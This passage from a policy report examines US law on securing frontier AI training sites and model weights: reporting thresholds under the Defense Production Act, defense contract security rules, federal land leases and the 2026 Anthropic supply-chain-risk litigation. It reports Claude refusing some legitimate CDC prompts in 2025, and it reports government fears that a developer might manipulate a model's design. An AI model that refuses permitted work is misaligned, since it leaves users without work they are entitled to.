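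The order set reporting thresholds to apply until Commerce wrote its own definitions. They covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They covered a cluster if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

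BIS started on January 26, 2024, with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The order relied on the Act's power to collect information, not the power to compel sales that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic two years later, as Lawfare noted at the time of that threat.

### The proposed quarterly rule

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024, would replace the one-time survey with quarterly reports. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was running a training job above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days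 to answer any follow-up. The questions would have to cover the order's topics, but BIS could add others.

After its first report, a company would have to file with BIS every quarter until it had gone seven quarters with nothing to report. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

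The Defense Production Act required the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to connect the reports to defense. In its proposal, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and well protected. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used the same kind of model. BIS said publicly that the information would help ensure that the technology met strict safety standards, could withstand cyberattacks and had limited risk of misuse.

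The AI companies raised few objections of principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds as the trigger for reporting.

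Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Three days later he signed another order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, directing officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of his own AI policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The regulatory tracker AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the quarterly reporting rule as proposed and never finalized. BIS doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but the order it was based on is no longer in force. Section 705 is unchanged, so a president who wanted the reports could order them again, though BIS would probably have to start with a new proposal.

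### The thresholds at the example campus

Each accelerator at the example campus performs 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them reach the cluster threshold:

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second

The campus has 500,000 accelerators, five times the threshold. If they run at a third of their rated speed, the time to reach the model threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^20 ÷ 3) = 600,000 seconds, or about 7 days

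Under the proposal, the cloud company would have reported the cluster, and the AI company would have reported its training runs. The data center developer, which owns only land and buildings, would have reported nothing. Some investment vehicles own chips and lease them to cloud companies. Such a vehicle might have had to report as well, because it would have "acquired" a cluster.

A week is short compared with the reporting schedule. In 90 days the campus could finish about 13 runs of that size, one after another. If the AI company decided on April 16 to start such a run, it could finish the model by April 23, and BIS might not learn of the run until July 15.

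Newer chips bring the same thresholds within reach of smaller sites. Abilene's planned 400,000 chips have the computing power of about a million of the example campus's accelerators, which makes each one about 2.5 times as fast:

| | Example campus | Abilene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | About 40,000 |
| Equipment power at that point | 200 megawatts | About 82 megawatts |
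| Whole site compared with the threshold | 5 times | About 10 times |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations at a third of rated speed | 7 days | 3.5 days |

A single one of Abilene's eight buildings would cross the cluster threshold. The model threshold also gets cheaper to reach as chips improve. A run of 10^26 operations on the example campus takes about 83 million accelerator-hours, or roughly $220 million at the regulated price worked out earlier. A chip four times as fast at the same hourly price would cut that to $55 million. In 2024 BIS wrote that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. If it stayed at 10^26, it would eventually cover many companies far from the frontier.

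Companies are learning to train equally capable models with less computing, as DeepSeek did when it beat GPT-4 for a small fraction of the cost. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently while covering a mediocre one that wasn't. The 2023 order told Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date, but a higher threshold is more likely to miss a dangerous model.

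How operations are counted also matters. The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and ignored the speed that chips gain by skipping zeros, but it didn't specify a numerical precision. Many chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a company that counted 8-bit operations might reach the threshold with 50,000 accelerators.

The proposal also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in one data center, and raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Two campuses with a fast enough link could count as one cluster. An operator could avoid reporting by dividing the example campus into five separate networks of 100,000 accelerators, each at the threshold but not above it. Few would do that just to avoid emailing reports, since it would make training one large model much harder, but they might if the threshold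 triggered expensive security duties.

### Was it lawful?

Critics argued that Congress had given the president a way to survey suppliers and that Biden had used it to start regulating AI. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar objection when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, saying that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" on American business owners and workers.

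Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, makes the most careful case against this use of the Act. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but says the information must help enforce or administer the Act, whose purpose is to ensure that critical goods are available for defense. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply, and that the reports looked more useful for writing future regulations than for any purchase or subsidy under the Act. Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine.

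The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* went further, calling the order a "backdoor licensing regime" and arguing that AI had very little provable connection to national defense. The second claim looks wrong now that the military has used AI for targeting in Iran. "Licensing" was also an exaggeration, because neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule let BIS stop a training run.

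Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, argues from the Act's text that the order is legal. The Act does not require a survey to be a single event, and its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for purposes other than weapons production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock quotes the former judge James Baker, who wrote in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", though Baker also expected its use on AI companies to be controversial.

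Bullock is probably right about the wording, since a power to require reports "by regulation" naturally covers recurring reports, and the 2003 sentence on industry studies gives an example of the power without limiting it to studies. The critics have more support in the history, because the 1994 assessment is a precedent for asking AI companies questions but not for asking them every quarter indefinitely.

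Mehra's brief also weakens its case by quoting passages on fraud, bias and the labeling of AI content. Those passages come from the order's general statement of aims, while section 4.2 refers to the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI" for purposes that include national defense. The cost argument is weak because, if the paperwork took 5,000 hours a year at $500 an hour, the whole industry would pay $2.5 million a year.

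A lawsuit would have had a better target in BIS's freedom to add questions on any topic, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope first. A company could now also object that the government may already have adequate data on what some frontier models can do, because Commerce's AI testing center and the NSA test them under voluntary arrangements. The government has much less data on how companies guard the weights. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to counter foreign adversaries, so critics and defenders of the 2023 order are closest to agreement on security reporting.

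No court decided any of this. Bullock thought only a company covered by the rule was likely to be able to sue, and none of the leading companies seemed interested. Then the revocation removed the order they would have challenged.

### What a new rule could demand

A new section 705 rule could fill many of the gaps in what the government knows about training sites, but it could not set a minimum level of security for them.

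| Subject | What the government could probably require | What it could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The campus | Its location, owners, tenant and computing power | Approval before construction |
| A training run | Notice of the plan and its size | A delay or a cancellation |
| Model weights | A list of who holds copies and how they protect them | Any minimum protection |
| Network records | Logs of outgoing data, kept for a set time | A limit on outgoing data |
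| A theft | A prompt report, even if nobody was hurt | Repair of the weakness that allowed it |

The power to make companies keep records may be the most useful part of section 705. CISA's proposed incident rule would only require a company to preserve the logs it already has. Under section 705, BIS could arguably require the cloud company to record traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, if it could explain how the records served a defense purpose. If an intruder then copied the weights through the maintenance network, investigators would at least have those records to examine.

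A rule could also require both companies to report the theft, which California's law would normally not require because nobody had been injured. The companies would also have to describe their security to the government, and a company that has to admit in writing that its maintenance network connects to the machines holding the weights may decide to disconnect the two. But a company that left the connection in place and reported it accurately would have complied.

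Section 705 also mentions inspecting "premises or property", so BIS could try to send inspectors to check a company's answers. A company that refused to let them in could probably insist on a warrant, as the Supreme Court allowed in 1978 for workplace safety inspections. Inspecting the model itself would be harder to justify. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the information power exists mainly to find weak points in supply chains, and that making a company hand over a model for testing doesn't fit any part of the Act. That argument is much weaker against a rule that requires only written answers.

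H.R. 7688 would bar the government from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information. BIS could still ask whether the cloud company runs background checks on its technicians, but it probably could not ask for the results.

Companies might worry most about what happens to their answers. The law on cyber incident reports generally stops agencies from using a company's own report to regulate it, but section 705 has no such protection. It forbids officials to "disclose" confidential answers without making clear whether that includes passing them to another agency. The answers would also go to Commerce, the department that cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. A complete set would show where every frontier training site is and how each one is defended, so BIS would have to guard it about as carefully as the companies guard their weights.

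## What security do defense contracts impose?

A company that works for the Pentagon agrees by contract to protect the information involved on any machine that holds it. Nobody at the example campus handles defense information, so these duties don't apply there. If a company there took a defense contract, the rules would protect the government's information, which usually doesn't include a model the company trains for its own business. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security terms that would cover model weights, but only for companies that supply it with AI.

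### Classified work

The rules for contractors that handle classified information are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, enforces them for the military's contractors and those of many civilian agencies.

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance sponsors it for a particular job that requires access to classified information. The cloud company at the example campus therefore couldn't get a clearance just to reassure its tenant. A sponsored company signs a security agreement with the government. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat program must be US citizens and pass background investigations. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting,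 according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to disclose any foreign holding of 5% or more in a class of its shares, along with foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign customers. Unlike the foreign-investment review that could already apply to the campus, this review doesn't require a pending deal and lasts as long as the clearance. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no board seat, a resolution that keeps it away from classified work may be enough. A foreign owner with control may have to sign a proxy agreement, which gives its votes to government-approved American citizens.

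A cleared company must run an insider-threat program, which gathers warning signs from its personnel, security and computer departments and monitors what people do on classified systems. The company must tell the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) about suspicious contacts, changes of ownership and damaging information about cleared employees. It must report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI, and must immediately report a cyberattack on a classified system to the Pentagon. DCSA inspects the company, usually with notice, and the company must inspect itself at least once a year. A company with serious failures can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work.

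These rules are far stricter than anything now in force at the campus, but they cover only the people, rooms and systems that handle classified material. A cloud company could keep its classified work in one locked building and run the building next door with ordinary commercial guards. Applying the rules to a whole training cluster would shut out most foreign researchers, because normally only US citizens can hold a clearance. Clearances also don't prevent all leaks. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with a Top Secret clearance, for posting classified documents in an online chat group.

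### Sensitive unclassified data

Many defense contractors hold controlled unclassified information, such as the technical drawings for an aircraft part, but no classified documents. A standard contract clause requires them to protect the unclassified information by following Special Publication 800-171 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements.

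Several of these requirements would be useful at a training site. The contractor must block network traffic by default and allow only what it has approved, which would make it harder to send out a terabyte of data unnoticed. Anyone who connects from outside to do maintenance must use multifactor authentication, and the connection must close when the work is done. The contractor must also control the use of portable drives.

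For years, contractors mostly graded their own cybersecurity. The Pentagon's scoring method starts at 110 and deducts one, three or five points for each missing requirement, so a score can fall well below zero. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104. An outside consultant later put the score at -142, and the company took almost a year to correct its entry in the Pentagon's database. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims over this and other cybersecurity failures.

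The Pentagon has since set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires some contractors to let outsiders check their work:

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or an accredited assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, in the most sensitive programs | 110, plus 24 aimed at advanced attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

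The Pentagon began putting these levels into contracts on November 10, 2025, at first mainly with self-assessment. Under its published schedule, outside assessment at Level 2 starts a year later, Level 3 starts in November 2027, and all applicable contracts are covered from November 2028. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt, and an ordinary subscription to an AI model might count as such a product.

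A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and let the Pentagon examine them if asked. The duty to report covers incidents on systems that hold defense information, even if the intruder took something else. A contractor would therefore have to report the theft of model weights stored on the same machines as defense data, but this clause wouldn't apply to weights on a separate network.

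Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misstates its security to win or keep a contract can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. Employees who report the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A contractor that honestly reports a bad score may lose the contract, but it doesn't owe damages under the Act.

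### Cloud services

Cloud companies that want the government's data go through a separate system. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, sorts them into low, moderate and high according to how much harm a breach would do. A contractor that keeps controlled defense information in a commercial cloud must choose one that meets at least the moderate standard or its equivalent. For its own use, the Pentagon adds impact levels:

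- **Level 2:** information that the public may see, and other data of low sensitivity.
- **Level 4:** controlled unclassified information.
- **Level 5:** more sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems.
- **Level 6:** information classified up to Secret.

Claude received authorization in June 2025 for FedRAMP High and for Levels 4 and 5, according to the California court's order. An authorization applies to a particular service with a defined boundary. That boundary includes the machines that run the model for government users and the copy of the weights on them, but normally not the site where the company trained the model.

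### Are model weights covered?

Officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Weights that an AI company trains on its own data for its own customers meet none of these conditions, however dangerous the model is. The definition of controlled unclassified information similarly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems if it didn't come from the government and wasn't created or held for it.

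Nuclear weapons are the main exception in American law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress could write a similar rule for the weights of the most capable models. Such a rule would raise free speech questions that the courts have never settled for nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

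A defense contract could subject some weights to the rules. Suppose the AI company at the example campus agrees to adapt its model for a missile program, using sensitive engineering data on a tenth of the machines. The adapted weights would probably count as controlled information, because the company developed them for the contract from the government's data. If the data were classified, the adapted weights probably would be too, since a model can sometimes reproduce its training data. Neither set of rules would cover the original weights. Yet the two versions might be nearly the same, so a thief who couldn't reach the adapted weights could steal the originals and get most of the value.

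The contract might not do much for the rest of the campus either. An assessor examines the machines that hold the defense data and anything that protects or connects to them, so the cheapest way to pass is to isolate the fifty thousand accelerators that do the defense work. If the cloud company's maintenance network still reached both parts of the site, the assessment would cover it, and the weights elsewhere on the campus would be better protected. But the cloud company would have a good reason to build a separate maintenance network for the defense machines and leave the old one unchanged.

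### What would it take to protect the weights?

The best-known attempt to answer this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
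| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies, at their highest priority | A thousand people, years and up to $1 billion |

A government with a $1 billion budget for stealing the model would spend about a twelfth of what the AI company would pay to rent the example campus for a year at the regulated price worked out earlier.

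RAND advises companies to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and hire outsiders to attack their defenses. For SL5, it suggests physical limits on how much data can leave, completely isolated networks, and special hardware that lets people use the weights without reading them. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

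The 110 requirements for sensitive data are mostly good general practice, so they probably belong near RAND's SL2. Level 3 of the certification program goes further, but it was built to protect engineering files that staff must open and exchange every day, and it sets no limit on the volume of outgoing data. The classified rules come closer to RAND's upper levels on personnel and isolation. But they are designed for a fairly small secret that few people need, while a training run spreads the weights across hundreds of thousands of chips that engineers constantly adjust.

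Later documents do not bind American training sites, and most set more modest goals. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop most non-state attackers but not sophisticated state programs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, asks signatories with the riskiest models to state which attackers they are defending against, including at least outside criminals and insiders. The White House's AI Action Plan, from the same month, called for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to lead the development of new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

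### What has Congress asked for?

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, is the closest thing to a federal requirement. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework covers a system's components, including its source code and model weights, and must address risks such as theft, tampering, insiders and weak suppliers. The Pentagon must add the standards to its procurement rules, building on existing programs such as the certification levels, and had to report its progress to Congress by mid-June 2026. The act also directs the NSA to write voluntary guidance for companies on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

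Section 1513 could set a minimum level of protection for weights, which no other current law does. It could cover both companies at the campus, because it extends to companies that host AI for the Pentagon as well as those that develop it. But the section tells an agency to write contract terms, and those terms impose nothing until they appear in a contract. A company can also avoid them by not selling to the military.

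Congress was still working on the 2027 defense bill in early December 2026. The House version would renew the 2015 information-sharing law, but the renewal would not impose any security requirements.

### Leases of federal land

The government can also set security terms when it leases sites to private companies. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which Biden signed six days before leaving office, told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers. The companies would pay for the sites and own what they built there.

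The order defined a frontier AI data center as one capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches the state of the art. This definition set no fixed threshold that could go out of date, but officials would have had to decide what the state of the art was.

The leases were to include far more demanding terms than a private landlord would ask for, as far as the law and the two departments' judgment allowed:

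| Subject | January 2025 order |
| --- | --- |
| Security | Follow cyber, physical and supply-chain standards for everything at the site, including model weights |
| Hardware | Meet heightened safeguards, set by regulation, with penalties |
| Testing | Sign an agreement with Commerce's AI testing center to assess the models for security risks |
| Investors | Report who is putting in money, and limit anyone the government objects to |
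| Government use | Offer models for national security work at market rates or better |
| Access | Plan to offer spare computing to startups on equal terms |

The security term applied to property at the site, whoever owned it. On the example campus, it would have protected the AI company's weights even though the cloud company runs the machines and the developer would probably have signed the lease. The testing term was narrower, because it bound only companies "owning or operating" the data center, which might have left out the tenant. The access term might have weakened security the same way a utility's duty to serve would.

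Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. Its replacement, which speeds up federal permits for data centers, also opens federal land to large projects but drops most of these conditions. Leases on military bases remain subject to the military's security needs, which concern the base more than the tenant's data. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes the current approach. At the department's Portsmouth site in Ohio, SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio are to deliver 10 gigawatts of new power for a data center complex. The document's conditions for technology companies come from a pledge to protect electricity customers and include paying for new power supplies and grid upgrades, but none of them concern security.

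The departments can still ask for more. The statute on leasing military land lets the armed services set terms they think will promote national defense or the public interest, so a single lease could still require everything in the table. Any future president could restore the terms by order, but only in new leases or in old ones that companies agree to amend.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

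Some procurement powers let the government remove a company from defense work altogether. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic in 2026, during a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It had also threatened to use Title I of the Defense Production Act in that dispute.

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that the military's contractors, suppliers and partners could no longer conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determination is dated March 3. It relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains:

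| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, take data from, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
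| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25 |

Neither statute mentions how well a company guards its own systems. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance and some of the highest cloud authorizations when the Pentagon designated it, and the government's case didn't depend on any weakness in how it stored its model weights.

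### What it meant for other contractors

Hegseth's post went much further than the law allows. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or military command. It doesn't cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally or give the Pentagon power over a contractor's unrelated business. The government conceded in court that no statute supported the post's ban on all commercial activity, though it never withdrew the post.

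According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work. They could also use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. A contractor who had read only the post would not have known this. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood in full, it could lose half or more of its defense-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026.

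The California court suspended the measures on March 26, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the other statute. As a result, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, contractors could do business with both Anthropic and the military but couldn't use Claude in Pentagon contracts for covered systems.

### The arguments

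The Pentagon's main argument changed during the case. In March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that a model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change after delivery, and that the company can't reach it, shut it down or see what users type. The government didn't rebut this, and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly train its preferences into the next version.

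Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no articulable reason to expect sabotage from a company that had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, and it could have stopped buying Claude through ordinary procurement. Lin also found that the official explanation was a pretext. Michael both wrote the risk assessment and negotiated the contract, and the day after the designation he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here". Lin ruled that the measures violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

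The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite result under the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions", as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a risk simply by enforcing restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

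Henderson's reading seems better than the majority's, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malice. On the majority's reading, almost any software license that limits what the customer may do could qualify its seller as a supply-chain risk. The government's concern is real, since training determines what a model refuses to do, and a refusal can harm a user without anyone intending harm. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. But a military buyer can test for refusals and buy from someone else if it finds them.

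The two rulings concern different statutes, so their statutory holdings can both stand. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request seemed to be still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases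 since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them.

### If the campus's tenant were designated

Suppose the Pentagon designated the AI company at the example campus, and the cloud company also sold services to the military. Under the February post, the cloud company would have had to give up either its defense contracts or a tenant paying around $11.6 billion a year. Amazon was in a similar position because it supplies computing to Anthropic and cloud services to the Pentagon. Under the statutes, the cloud company could keep both customers as long as it kept the tenant's models out of its work on covered military systems.

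The designation wouldn't require anyone to protect the weights better, and could leave them less protected. A facility clearance lasts only while the company needs access to classified information, so an AI company that lost its classified work could also lose its clearance, along with the inspections and insider-threat program that came with it. Any security terms the Pentagon writes under section 1513 wouldn't apply either, because the company would no longer be selling the Pentagon any AI.
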